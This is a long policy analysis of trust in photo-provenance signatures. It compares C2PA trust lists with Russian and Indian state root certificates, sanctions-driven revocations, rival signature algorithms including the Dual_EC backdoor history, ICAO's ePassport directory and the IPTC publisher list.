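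The Russian state is also well placed to use such a certificate to inspect traffic. Mediazona points out that internet providers already have state inspection equipment on their lines, and EFF warned in 2022 that the root could be used this way. Neither describes a case in which Russia has done this. That may be why browser makers blocked Kazakhstan's root but still let people install Russia's.

Until the summer of 2026, hardly any websites used Russia's national root. IPinfo's *GlobalSign is Revoking SSL Certificates for Russian Websites* (2026) found state certificates on 17 of about 165,000 .ru domains on 15 June, while Let's Encrypt had about 74% and GlobalSign 13.4%. The banks had not yet switched, so the number of sites is probably higher now. The number of sites is a poor measure of how many people are affected, because a few large banks can get the root onto far more phones than thousands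 of small websites could.

The government wants wider use of its certificates. In November the ministry drafted a decree to create a state information system, the "National Certification Centre", that would make certificates easier to issue, according to Prime's *Минцифры предложило упростить получение сертификатов безопасности сайтов* (2026). TechRadar's *Russian websites could soon be easy pickings for hackers* cites an estimate that the change costs each larger company 10 to 50 million roubles and takes up to six months.

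GreatFire's *Well-intentioned decisions have just made it easier for Putin* argued that foreign companies' withdrawal would strengthen the state's control over the Russian internet. The claim seemed exaggerated in May 2022, when Jonker and colleagues found only 170 of the state's certificates in use. It seems more plausible now because bank customers have a practical reason to install the state's root certificate, which many would otherwise have avoided.

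### India's root and its browser

India's national root belongs to the Controller of Certifying Authorities, a body under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology that licenses the country's CAs. In July 2014 Google found false certificates for several of its domains. *Indian CA Issues Rogue Certificates* (Woodfield, 2014) reports that the certificates came from the National Informatics Centre (NIC), a government agency that held several intermediate certificates under the national root.

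Google blocked the false certificates and later limited India's national root in Chrome to a few Indian domains. Microsoft, whose root store included the root, withdrew trust from three NIC certificates (PKI Consortium, 2014). Browsers and operating systems then stopped including the root, according to The Hindu's *In push for made-in-India browser, a mandate to trust government encryption* (2025). The newspaper describes the affair as a security breach at NIC, and there is no sign that the government ordered the certificates.

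India then looked for a browser that would accept its root. In 2023 the ministry announced a competition to build an Indian browser and required entries to trust the national root. The Week's *Zoho's web browser Ulaa emerges victorious at Indian Web Browser Development Challenge* (2025) reports that 434 teams registered. The Indian software company Zoho won with its browser Ulaa and received ten million rupees, about $115,000.

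Officials gave two main reasons. Arvind Kumar, then the Controller, wanted a stronger position in negotiations with Mozilla and Google over the requirements they place on India. S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, wanted a browser that would still work if India lost its connection to the global internet.

The Internet Governance Project's *Indigenous Web Browsers in India* (2025) doubts that the programme achieves self-reliance. All three prizewinners built on Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome. The article considers control of the trust list the most important part of the project, and argues that the government should improve its own certification instead of requiring private browsers to accept it. That advice addresses the cause of the 2014 exclusion but does less about India's dependence on foreign root stores, which has grown since. When Zoho won, eMudhra was the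 only Indian organisation with a root that the main browsers trusted. It left the global website-certificate business in October 2026, after its weak keys came to light.

India's rules on synthetic content do not use the national root. An amendment to its rules for online intermediaries, in force since 20 February 2026, requires services that create such content to label it. As far as technically feasible, they must also embed permanent metadata or another provenance mechanism, including a unique identifier for the service. Large social platforms must ask users whether their uploads are synthetic and check the answers by technical means.

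The amendment does not name a signer, CA, trust list or root, and it does not require a signature. An AI company could comply with a C2PA manifest signed using a certificate from an American CA, or possibly with an unsigned text record like China's. But the ministry behind the amendment also oversees the national root. It has already made trust in that root a condition of one programme, so it could plausibly require the same for provenance.

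### Sanctions and cameras

No camera maker or newsroom is known to have lost a C2PA certificate because of sanctions, so what follows is an inference from the Russian website cases and C2PA's rules.

If the United States and the EU sanctioned a camera maker in state A, the maker could lose C2PA's approval, because the coalition is legally American, and lose its supply of certificates from listed CAs.

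A camera maker whose certificates were revoked would also have fewer alternatives than a Russian website. Let's Encrypt can certify a domain automatically without asking what company is behind it, and HARICA cited the same feature of its own certificates as a reason not to revoke them. A CA that certifies a camera knows who the maker is, just as a CA knows which company holds an extended validation certificate, the type GlobalSign revoked first. The Russian banks changed CAs within days, but a camera maker would have to find another CA on C2PA's list and then install new certificates on cameras it had already sold, some of them offline.

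If a CA revoked a camera's certificate because of sanctions, a strict validator might also reject authentic photographs taken years before the sanctions began. A CA that only needs to end a business relationship could let the certificate expire instead, which would leave timestamped pictures valid. The Russian cases suggest that CAs under legal pressure may revoke certificates rather than wait for them to expire.

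C2PA could reduce this damage. The X.509 certificate format has separate revocation codes for a stolen key and a withdrawn privilege. If a CA used the withdrawn-privilege code for sanctions, validators could reject new pictures but keep accepting those with a trustworthy timestamp from before the revocation. Validators would have to treat the two codes differently, and CAs would have to use them honestly.

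A newsroom in A would be less exposed as long as it used foreign cameras. A Japanese camera's certificate identifies the product, so sanctions on the newsroom would not by themselves make its pictures fail verification. The newsroom could still lose any certificate in its own name and access to the online service that supplies certificates to its cameras. Sanctions aimed at a state broadcaster could also hurt independent outlets, as suggested by the revocations at Russian organisations that were not on sanctions lists.

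A's government could then offer its own root. Pictures signed under it would be Trusted in validators that included the root, but at most Valid in others. The state broadcaster could accept that if it cared mainly about viewers at home. It would suit an independent newspaper poorly, because the state's certificate would give foreign readers no assurance and the newspaper would have to request it from a government it might be investigating.

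A root certificate for photographs would let a government make its forgeries look trustworthy to its own public. It would not let the government read anyone's messages, so Kazakhstan's motive for a web root mostly would not apply. The forgeries would also be harder to expose than interception. Sundara Raman's team could recognise a false certificate for Facebook because Facebook had a real one for comparison. A forged picture of a village fire that never happened has no original, and if the government also made up the camera that supposedly took it, no manufacturer could disown it.

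## Rival signature algorithms: American curves, Chinese SM2 and Russian GOST

A shared trust list works only if each state's software can verify the other's signatures. Suppose a Chinese certificate authority (CA) is on a list that Chinese and American viewers both accept, and it certifies a camera that signs with China's SM2 algorithm. A validator that doesn't support SM2 cannot verify the camera's pictures, even if its user trusts the CA. Russia also has a national algorithm, GOST, and both China and Russia have reasons to distrust the American ones.

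### The seven algorithms C2PA supports

A C2PA validator checks the signature algorithm before the trust list. Under version 2.3 of the C2PA specification, a validator must reject any manifest whose signature algorithm is on neither the "allowed" nor the "deprecated" list, regardless of who certified the signer.

The open-source c2pa library can sign with seven algorithms, according to its page *Cryptographic library support*. Version 1.0 of the specification allowed the same seven, according to an older page, *Enum c2pa::SigningAlg*, so the list seems to have changed little.

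| Name in C2PA | Algorithm |
|---|---|
| ES256, ES384, ES512 | ECDSA, an American elliptic-curve standard, normally with the curves P-256, P-384 and P-521 |
| Ed25519 | A rival elliptic-curve signature that uses Curve25519, designed by the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein |
| PS256, PS384, PS512 | RSA, an older method that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers |

C2PA does not accept SM2, GOST or post-quantum signatures (those designed to withstand quantum computers). It also does not accept the national hash functions that SM2 and GOST normally use.

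Timestamps have the same problem. A validator ignores a timestamp that uses an unlisted algorithm and treats the picture as if it had no timestamp. If a Russian timestamp authority signed with GOST, its customers' pictures would fail in ordinary validators as soon as the cameras' certificates expired.

### When the law requires SM2 or GOST

China published SM2 in 2010, and Russia's current signature standard, GOST R 34.10, dates from 2012. Both use elliptic curves and are in the international standard ISO/IEC 14888-3, so foreign developers could implement them.

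Neither China nor Russia requires its own algorithm for every signature. China's Cryptography Law, in force since January 2020, has special rules for state secrets and requires operators of certain critical infrastructure to use commercial cryptography and have it assessed. Assessors in practice look for the national algorithms. A company that signs its AI labels for the public has more freedom to choose its algorithm. In Russia, a "qualified" electronic signature has the legal force of a handwritten one, but the signer must use a tool certified by the Federal Security Service, which in practice means GOST.

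A Russian court might therefore want a GOST signature on a photograph submitted as an official document, while a Moscow newspaper could print one signed with ECDSA. Even Russia's national root certificate for websites uses RSA, which foreign browsers can verify.

### Dual_EC and the unexplained seeds

Suspicion of American algorithms began long before provenance schemes existed. *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2015) recounts that in the early 1990s supporters of RSA accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) of putting a back door in DSA, the predecessor of ECDSA. These supporters were promoting a competing product, so their accusation is weak evidence.

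Dual_EC is a much stronger case. NIST, the US standards agency, adopted this random number generator in 2006. It uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. It starts with a secret number *u*, outputs most of the x-coordinate of *uQ*, then uses the x-coordinate of *uP* as its next secret number.

Whoever chose the points could have picked a number *e* and set *P* = *eQ*. That person could then recover *uQ* from the output by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the missing bits. Multiplying *uQ* by *e* gives *uP*, since *e*(*uQ*) = *u*(*eQ*) = *uP*, and this reveals the next secret number and all later output.

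Such a back door can expose signing keys. Every ECDSA signature uses a fresh secret number *k* and consists of two public numbers, *r* and *s*. Anyone who learns *k* can calculate the signing key:

*sk* = (*sk*₀ − *h*) / *r* mod *n*, where *sk*₀ = *s* × *k*

Here *h* is the message's hash and *n* is a public constant of the curve. A device that used Dual_EC to generate both *k* and numbers it sent openly could reveal its signing key.

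Bernstein and Lange (2016), in *Failures in NIST's ECC standards*, cite news reports from September 2013 that the NSA had a $250 million-a-year programme to weaken commercial security, and that the agency had put a back door in the random number generator Dual_EC. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014.

The reports also raised doubts about the NIST curves, including P-256. Each has the form *y*² = *x*³ − 3*x* + *b*, and the hash of a 20-byte seed determines *b*. The NSA supplied the seeds without explaining them. The agency could not choose a hash's output directly, but it could have tried seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness that only it knew about.

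*How to manipulate curve standards* (2015) models this as an exchange in which an authority offers a curve with supporting data and the public decides whether to accept it. If the public accepts unexplained seeds, the authority can try as many as its computing power allows.

### Where the seeds came from

Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026) reported that the seeds for the American curves came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, started from the computer's clock. One of the company's AI models found this explanation. The usual story had been that Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, hashed a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and forgot the exact words.

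Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reproduced the result with his own program. It starts the drand48 random number generator with the time in seconds, uses each 20 bytes of output as a seed, and tests whether that seed gives a valid curve. The P-256 seed was the 1,842nd that the generator produced when started at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

This leaves little room for a search. The years 1997 and 1998 contained about 63 million seconds, or roughly 2²⁶. Valsorda also allows for the NSA choosing among the first 16 acceptable curves from each starting time, which makes about 2³⁰, or a billion, possibilities. Bernstein and Lange had described an attack in which the NSA used 2⁷⁰ possibilities, about a trillion times as many, to find a rare weak curve. Valsorda concludes that the finding completely rules out that attack.

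The generator produced about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and nobody knows why the agency skipped the others. Valsorda's allowance of 16 curves should cover this. The finding does not clear the NSA of suspicion over Dual_EC. It also cannot rule out a weakness common to all curves of this kind, since the agency would not have needed a special seed to exploit one.

### The undisclosed weaknesses of December 2026

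In October, Valsorda recommended the NIST curves over Curve25519. Less than seven weeks later, he was urging engineers to move away from 256-bit curves of both kinds.

On 2 December the NSA told operators of classified US systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The same day, it and other US agencies disclosed that AI companies had privately reported discoveries about some cryptography now in use. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI confirming that each company had found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying this cryptography while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses "have always existed", but do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. The companies named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

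The NSA told operators to look for algorithms outside its approved lists, including elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, but still allowed P-384 and RSA as stopgaps. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, takes this as a sign that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, adds that the NSA typically recommends only one algorithm from each family, so leaving one out does not mean it is insecure.

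*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) relays Bruce Schneier's report that a reliable source had told him P-256 was "broken". Schneier warned that cryptographers, unlike most people, can use the word even when an attack is too expensive to carry out. None of this is official, and Hurst is right that the public wording cannot settle the matter.

According to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report published by Geo News, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request. The agency is considering requiring security clearances for sensitive work and a right to see significant findings first. This secrecy matters between hostile states because the US government knows more than its rivals.

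If a weakness let someone calculate signing keys from public keys, an intelligence agency could forge the picture of the burned village without giving a CA an order or tampering with a camera. The signature would be the same kind as an honest maker's. There is no public evidence that the NSA can do this, and the companies have not said whether the weaknesses affect signatures. But the Chinese and Russian governments have to consider the possibility, given the NSA's history with Dual_EC.

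They would not necessarily be safer with their own algorithms. SM2 and GOST also depend on elliptic curves, and their users cannot tell whether these algorithms share the problem without knowing what the AI companies found. The American advantage is also unlikely to last. Soghoian told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," and some estimates in the agency's report put Chinese AI models only 90 days behind American ones.

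### Old photographs after an algorithm fails

A broken algorithm casts doubt on old pictures as well as new ones, because an attacker can backdate fakes. Removing one CA doesn't fix this, because every certificate that uses the algorithm has the same weakness.

An old timestamp helps only if the attacker cannot forge that too. Archives of signed documents deal with this by renewing timestamps before the old algorithm fails. For a photograph, it could work like this:

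1. In June 2025 a camera signs a picture with algorithm X, and a timestamp authority also signs with X.
2. In January 2027 an archive gets a new timestamp, under algorithm Y, for the picture, its signature, its certificates and the first timestamp together.
3. In 2029 someone finds a practical way to forge signatures under X.
4. In 2040 a validator verifies the Y timestamp. It establishes that the whole package existed in January 2027, before anyone could forge X, so the validator can still rely on the 2025 timestamp.

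Under C2PA's version 2.3 timestamp rules, a validator uses a separately stored timestamp only if the one in the signature is missing or fails. It then checks whether that timestamp's date falls within the validity period of the camera's certificate. If the certificate expired in 2026, a picture relying on a renewed timestamp from 2027 would fail validation.

The validation rules also set no cut-off dates for the listed algorithms. If C2PA moved X to its deprecated list, validators would keep accepting new forgeries, but if it removed X, they would reject every photograph signed with it. C2PA needs a rule that accepts an X signature only if a sound timestamp shows it was made before X failed.

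As with a compromised CA, someone would have to choose the cutoff date. Because the weakness would have existed from the start, an intelligence agency may have been able to use it for years before an AI company found it. Archives would benefit from renewing their timestamps now and keeping the new ones outside the C2PA manifest until validators can use them.

### Separate post-quantum programmes

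The US, South Korea and China have started separate programmes to choose replacements.

| Country | Post-quantum signatures | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| United States | ML-DSA, based on lattice problems; SLH-DSA, based on hash functions | NIST published both standards in August 2024 |
| South Korea | HAETAE, based on lattice problems; AIMer, based on symmetric cryptography | A national competition selected both in January 2025 |
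| China | To be chosen through its own programme | A state cryptography institute invited proposals from around the world in February 2025 |

Other states have less reason to suspect ML-DSA than the old American curves, because a largely European team designed it and NIST selected it in an open international competition. The NSA also requires it for classified American systems, though that may not reassure a rival government.

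Different algorithms can share the same risk. ML-DSA and HAETAE both depend on lattice problems, so one mathematical advance could weaken both. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, another lattice signature. HAWK relies on a different lattice problem from ML-DSA, and the attack affected no system in use, but it shows how quickly confidence in a new design can change.

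C2PA could adopt ML-DSA without designing all the formats itself. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has drafted a way to use ML-DSA in the IETF message syntax that timestamps use. It has also drafted a way to combine ML-DSA with ECDSA in the IETF signature format that C2PA uses. Camera makers would still have to update or replace the hardware that protects their keys.

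### Signing a picture twice

C2PA's rules already allow a maker that sells cameras in rival states to include a signature under each state's algorithm. The camera could sign the picture's hash with SM2, put the result in a custom assertion, and then sign the whole manifest with ECDSA. An ordinary validator would check that nobody had altered that assertion, but would not verify the SM2 signature inside it. A Chinese validator could verify that signature against a Chinese trust list.

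The RFC Editor's *Hybrid Signature Spectrums* warns that an attacker may be able to strip one of two separable signatures. An attacker who broke SM2 could remove the ECDSA signature and show Chinese viewers a forgery signed only with SM2. Chinese validators could guard against this by requiring both signatures from cameras known to produce both, but they would then have to verify ECDSA and trust a foreign CA.

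A composite signature combines signatures from two algorithms and is valid only if both are valid. IETF's *PQ Composite ML-DSA* (2024) defines thirteen combinations of ML-DSA with older algorithms such as RSA and ECDSA. This protects against the failure of either algorithm, but it suits hostile states poorly because a composite of SM2 and ECDSA would require viewers on both sides to accept both algorithms, which is the problem dual signing is meant to avoid.

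The extra data adds little to a file's size. An ECDSA signature on P-256 and an SM2 signature are 64 bytes each. With the middle version of ML-DSA, a post-quantum algorithm, a signature is 3,309 bytes and a public key is 1,952. A manifest with certificates for the camera and one intermediate CA contains three signatures and two public keys, which total about 14 kilobytes with ML-DSA and about 320 bytes with ECDSA. Even two post-quantum sets would add less than 1% to a five-megabyte photograph.

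The hardware and approvals would cost more because the maker would need to protect two keys in every camera, obtain certificates in two countries, and perhaps let both governments inspect the same security chip. Each government might worry about what the other had learned from the inspection. A flaw like Nikon's would also defeat both signatures, because the camera would put both on the same fake.

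## Electronic passports: every state its own root

A foreign border gate can verify a Russian passport against a Russian root certificate, even though browsers reject the separate state root that Russia uses for websites. An electronic passport has a chip containing data that the issuing state has signed. Each state has its own root, and no higher authority certifies it. More than 145 states issued such passports by 2022, according to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets passport standards.

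### From the passport office to the border gate

Suppose a citizen of state A flies to state B. ICAO's *ePassport Validation Roadmap Tool Basics* and ID World Magazine's *Certifying Digitally for True Security* describe most of the following steps:

1. A's government runs a certificate authority (CA) for its passports. The CA uses its root key to certify "document signers", the keys that A uses to sign the passports themselves.
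2. When A issues a passport, it writes the holder's details and photograph to the chip, hashes these files, and signs the hashes with a document signer's key.
3. At the border, B's gate reads the chip, hashes the files again, and compares the results with the signed hashes.
4. The gate verifies the signature with the document signer's certificate, then verifies that certificate with A's root, which B obtained and accepted earlier.
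5. It confirms that A has not revoked the certificates.
6. It compares the photograph on the chip with the traveller's face.

Steps 3 to 5 detect altered data but not an exact copy of a chip. To detect copies, many passports have a separate key inside the chip, which the gate can test.

Hornek (2026), in *ICAO Doc 9303 & Post Quantum Cryptography (PQC)*, calls this a "State managed (Sovereign) trust framework – no single root". A controls signing and certifying, while B controls which roots its gates accept and what its officers see. B therefore controls listing, which it did not when A forged the picture of the burned village.

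A's root is also valid only for A's passports, whereas a web CA can usually certify any site. A's passport authority can sign a false passport in A's name, but not a Japanese passport that B's border gate would accept.

### How states exchange roots

States can exchange roots directly. ICAO's *ePassport Validation Roadmap Tool Access* lists diplomatic couriers, email and downloads from the issuing authority's website as possible channels. If a root arrives by email, the receiving state has to confirm it separately, for example against a printed hash sent by diplomatic mail. Otherwise an attacker who intercepted the email could substitute his own root and sign passports in the sending state's name.

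Direct exchange becomes laborious as more states take part. With 145 states there are 145 × 144 / 2 = 10,440 pairs, and a state that replaces its root must notify the other 144.

A master list reduces this work. It is a signed file of roots collected by a state or organisation, and other states can download it if they trust whoever compiled it. ICAO has published its own since March 2020. A state first deposits its root with ICAO in a "key import ceremony". ICAO's *PKD Board Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 24 ceremonies that year, 13 of them with a representative present in Montreal. ICAO signs the list with a key certified by the United Nations' passport authority. According to ICAO, the version of 24 September 2026 contained 597 certificates.

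ICAO also runs the Public Key Directory, which opened in 2007. It holds document signers' certificates, revocation lists and master lists, and it uses each state's deposited root to check what that state uploads. Anyone can download the contents manually for free. Participants, who paid about $18,400 for 2026, can automate their downloads.

The directory distributes certificates without requiring anyone to accept them. Under ICAO's conditions for the master list, any recipient "must determine its own policies for establishing trust" in its contents. Until 2021, the directory kept a separate section for certificates that broke ICAO's technical rules. ICAO explains in its FAQ that the directory ended this practice because it did not consider itself a regulator. C2PA, by contrast, approves both the CAs and the products on its lists.

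The directory never holds the states' signing keys, so its operator matters less than a CA does. In 2026 the German state printer, Bundesdruckerei, handed the system over to another company, Netrust (*Ten years of safe travel worldwide*, Bundesdruckerei, 2026). No state had to reissue a passport because of the change.

### Rivals in the same directory

The directory had 110 participants in June 2026 (ICAO, 2026). According to ICAO's list of participants, the United States joined in 2007, China in 2008, Russia in 2012 and Iran in 2014. The United States and China sit on the directory's 15-member governing board. Russia and Ukraine were still participants at the end of 2025, nearly four years after Russia's full-scale invasion.

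This shows that hostile states can use the same directory, but not that they accept each other's roots. The United States could take part and still leave Iran's root out of its border systems. It could also accept the root, verify an Iranian passport and refuse the traveller entry. When one state verifies another's passport, it accepts only that the other state issued it, which probably makes cooperation easier.

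Both states gain from taking part, because B can detect altered passports and A's citizens may cross borders faster. ICAO adds that wider verification of a country's passports can count in its favour when other states consider visa-free travel. Joining is voluntary, and ICAO (2026) says states decide by weighing the costs and benefits. The number of participants has grown from 66 in mid-2019.

The participants include the United Nations, the European Union and Bermuda, which are not states. Hong Kong and Macao have their own entries but share China's country code, so border systems tell the three apart by the organisation named in the certificate. Israel, Pakistan, Poland and South Africa were not participants at the end of 2025. Taiwan, which is not an ICAO member, was also missing, so other states have to obtain its certificates elsewhere. A provenance directory run by a UN agency could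 face the same disputes over who counts as a state.

### Missing certificates and unchecked chips

At the end of 2025 the directory had 107 participants, but ICAO's master list contained roots from only 95 issuers. Some of the gap may come from new participants, which have 15 months to become active before they owe the full fee. But even established participants don't have to publish master lists or update them by a deadline. In September 2026, ICAO was still urging existing participants to "redouble their efforts" to use the directory fully.

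If state A starts signing passports with a new key before state B has the certificates needed to verify it, B's passport gates cannot distinguish a genuine passport from a forgery. B can send the traveller to an officer, who inspects the document and asks questions, but a newspaper reader who sees an unverifiable photograph has no equivalent official to consult.

Some border authorities don't verify the signature at all. According to ID World Magazine, a trade publication that gives no figures, some don't know about the check, and others skip the step that links the document signer to a trusted source. A gate that skips this step will accept a passport that a forger has signed with his own key. In February 2018, US senators Ron Wyden and Claire McCaskill complained that American border officers could read passport chips but lacked the software to verify the signatures, although the United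 States had been in the directory for more than ten years. Without this check, ICAO says, an electronic passport has "little advantage" over an ordinary one.

### Genuine passports in false names

No signature check can reveal that a state knowingly issued a passport in a false name. British police say two Russian military intelligence officers flew to London in March 2018, before the nerve agent attack in Salisbury, on Russian passports in the names Alexander Petrov and Ruslan Boshirov. Russia denies involvement in the attack. If the passport office signed the passports' chips in the usual way, the signatures would have passed the check at a British border gate, and the men's faces would have matched the photos on the chips.

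A state that discovers such a case has no good remedy within the signature system. If it removed the other state's root, the passports of millions of ordinary travellers would fail the electronic check, and the next intelligence officer could still present his passport to a human inspector. Visas, watch lists and intelligence work are more useful. Passport signatures are still valuable because most of the passports a state issues are accurate, and its citizens need other countries to trust those passports.

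### Vaccination certificates and the need to join

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments built similar systems for proof of vaccination, testing and recovery. The largest was the EU Digital COVID Certificate. National authorities signed the certificates, and a shared gateway distributed the public keys to other countries. The European Commission decided which outside countries could connect, whereas the passport directory has no such gatekeeper.

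The EU system connected 76 countries and territories, according to the World Health Organization (WHO, 2025). Only four were in WHO's African region: Benin, Cabo Verde, Seychelles and Togo. WHO's *Global Digital Health Certification Network* gives a total of 78, made up of all 27 EU members and 51 others. ICAO also opened a free Health Master List to any issuer, but it was no longer receiving new certificates in 2025.

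WHO took over the EU's technology in 2023 and now runs its successor, the Global Digital Health Certification Network, which works much like the passport system. Each participant has its own signing authority, which certifies short-lived document signers. WHO distributes the public keys but takes no part in checking people's certificates. According to WHO, participants must state in their applications which other jurisdictions' keys and processes they accept. The network is meant for more than COVID-19. For example, WHO (2024) describes a pilgrim in Saudi Arabia who shows a health worker a code that leads to a signed medical summary from their home country.

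In May 2024 WHO listed 77 participants, but many were still preparing to join. A working version of its technical guide, dated May 2026, lists 34 countries and territories in the live network (WHO (2026)). The United States, China, Russia and Iran appear on neither list.

The figures are hard to compare because they count countries at different stages of joining, but the incentive to join was much stronger in 2021. A country that joined the EU system then could help its citizens travel again and its hotels reopen. WHO ended the global emergency in May 2023, and its successor to the EU system offers real but less urgent benefits. Evidently, sound technology and a neutral host are not enough to bring every major power into a network, because states also need a pressing reason to join.

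### Why photographs are harder

A passport issued by state A describes one of A's own nationals. Other countries generally accept that A decides who its citizens are, even if they consider its government dishonest. A has no comparable authority over what happened in a village in state B. Its signature on a photograph of the village can show that A vouches for the picture, but gives people in B little reason to believe the picture is accurate.

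A state may also have less reason to be honest when it signs photographs than when it issues passports. A wants its passports to pass inspection because B can turn travellers away at the border. But people can see a photograph before anyone checks it, and A may gain more from a forged picture of an atrocity than it loses if B later removes A's root.

Fewer than 600 root certificates on ICAO's list cover the passports of a large share of the world's issuers, so a few roots could also support millions of cameras. The location of the signing keys is a harder problem than scale. A passport office can guard a few document signers in a secure building, but camera keys are inside devices held by millions of owners. The Nikon case showed that one inventive owner can get around a camera's safeguards.

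Photographs also have to last longer than passports. Hornek describes the threat from quantum computers as urgent because states are now signing passports that will remain valid for ten years. One response under discussion is to shorten that period, but an archive cannot shorten the useful life of a war photograph.

If validators accepted only national roots, a state could deny an investigative newspaper a certificate, just as it can already deny a dissident a passport.

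### What provenance schemes could copy

The passport model fits official statements best. A government is the proper authority on what it has published, much as it is on who its citizens are. Each state could have a root for its ministries, armed forces and election commission, and deposit it in a neutral directory. If a fake video showed B's president declaring war, a newspaper in A could check whether B's government had signed it. Both states would have a strong reason to join, because each would want foreigners to recognise forgeries made in its name.

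Such a signature would help little with leaks. A genuine secret recording of B's president would have no official signature, and B could cite its absence to deny that the recording was real.

The most useful feature to copy for cameras is the limit on what each root can certify. In the earlier example, A ordered a CA to certify a false camera in the name of a well-known maker. If validators accepted certificates for a Japanese maker only from a CA that the maker had chosen in advance, A's order would fail. A could still certify a false camera from one of its own makers, but the forgery would be traceable to A. The limit would not stop A from misusing a genuine Japanese camera.

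Provenance schemes could also separate distributing certificates from deciding whether to accept them. The cryptographer Christian Paquin proposes trust lists for C2PA and would let whoever runs the validator decide which list to trust. He points to a health-certificate directory that named more than 600 signers in a public file. Programs fetched and checked the signers' keys every day. A provenance directory could work this way and borrow ICAO's safeguard of confirming each root through a second channel. The United States and China could then download the same file of certificates and accept different ones.

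## Decentralised alternatives: several lists, self-issued identities and public logs

Paquin's proposal is one way to spread power over provenance. News organisations, identity developers, internet engineers and blockchain companies have worked on others. Their designs remove some single points of control, but in each one somebody still decides which names, logs or ledgers to trust.

### A list of news publishers

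In September 2024 the news standards body IPTC launched its own trust list. IPTC names eight publishers on it: the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, Germany's WDR and Deutsche Welle, France's AFP and France Télévisions, Norway's NTB and Ireland's RTÉ. Other publishers were still obtaining certificates. The six countries are all on good terms, so no dispute between hostile states has yet tested the list.

Joining usually works like this:

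1. The publisher applies, and IPTC checks that it is a genuine news organisation.
2. IPTC issues a credential, valid for one year, that names the officer who may request a certificate.
3. The publisher creates its own key pair. A certificate authority (CA) confirms that the organisation exists and that the person asking acts for it, then certifies the public key.
4. IPTC checks that the certificate matches the credential and adds it to the list.

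IPTC's certificate policy, updated on 2 November 2026, normally requires the certificate to come from one of five CAs: DigiCert, D-Trust, GlobalSign, SSL.com or Trufo. The certificate costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars a year.

IPTC's list contains the publishers' own certificates, not the CAs' roots, which makes compelled issuance much harder. If a government orders one of the five CAs to certify a false key in the BBC's name, a validator that uses IPTC's list will not recognise the key, because IPTC never added that certificate. The government would also have to deceive or compel IPTC. With C2PA's list, compelling one CA is enough. However, IPTC has to deal with every publisher individually. IPTC's *Preserving Media Provenance Metadata with C2PA* (2025) describes scaling up to a large number of publishers as one of its committee's main tasks.

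IPTC confirms who a publisher is without judging its editorial position, but it still has to decide what counts as a news publisher. A state broadcaster that reads out its government's script would be a hard case. The CAs must also confirm that the publisher is registered in a "supported jurisdiction", so a government could cut off a newspaper's supply of certificates by striking it off the company register, at least until the newspaper registered abroad. A CA can also revoke a certificate under its own rules. DigiCert and GlobalSign have revoked website certificates belonging to sanctioned Russian organisations. IPTC tells validators not to trust a revoked certificate just because it is still on the list.

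For old material, IPTC's policy is better than the browsers' practice. IPTC leaves expired certificates on the list, so validators can still check what a publisher signed while those certificates were valid.

### A second signature for the publisher

At the launch, publishers signed the C2PA manifest themselves, which IPTC (2024) called "a key requirement for many media outlets". C2PA then restricted trusted manifest signatures to products that had passed its Conformance Program, and so changed how a list it does not run has to work. A publisher could put its own signing tool through the program, but otherwise its name had to appear somewhere other than the manifest signature.

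The publisher's name now goes into an identity assertion, a statement inside the manifest that the publisher signs with its own key. The camera or editing program signs the manifest itself. The signed part of the assertion refers to the hash of the picture, so nobody can move the assertion to another picture without making it invalid. The Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), part of the Decentralized Identity Foundation, writes the specification for identity assertions.

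Kaptur's *Content Provenance Grows Up* (2026), a trade account of an IPTC summit in Toronto, reports a draft statement for the music, entertainment, advertising and news industries that C2PA alone is insufficient and that every tool should also support CAWG. Few tools supported it by then, and in July 2026 IPTC (2026) knew of only one certified signing product with built-in support for the approach it recommends. The product came from Trufo, which is also one of the five CAs.

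Kaptur also describes a study in three countries in which provenance information raised people's trust in a news picture and its source, most of all for outlets they had trusted less to begin with. This helps an honest newspaper that few people know, but it also gives a propaganda outlet a strong reason to seek a listing.

### Validators that read more than one list

CAWG requires every compliant validator to support IPTC's list as one of the standard lists for identity certificates. IPTC's own validator, Origin Verify, has shown which list a signer is on since an update in April (IPTC, 2026). Viewers learn more from a result such as "certified camera, publisher on the IPTC list" than from a single word like "Trusted".

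The same approach could work between hostile states. A validator in state B might report that a video's signer was on state A's official press list but not on IPTC's, and let the viewer decide how much weight to give that. The validator would first have to know that A's list existed. Paquin's *Trust List Information* suggests that a manifest could link to a page about the signer's list, so that the validator can explain an unfamiliar signer instead of calling it unknown. But a forger could build a respectable-looking website for an invented press council and link to that. The validator would therefore have to present the link as the signer's own claim, and many viewers would probably overlook that caveat.

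### Identifiers that people issue themselves

Most individuals will not buy a certificate that costs hundreds of dollars a year. *C2PA & CAWG* (Perry and Scouten, 2025) describes a second kind of identity assertion for them. A company called an aggregator, such as a software maker, checks that a photographer controls certain social media accounts or a website, or looks at her identity document, and then signs a statement to that effect. Because the aggregator holds the signing key, not the photographer, a government could order it to attach her name to a forgery without access to her phone.

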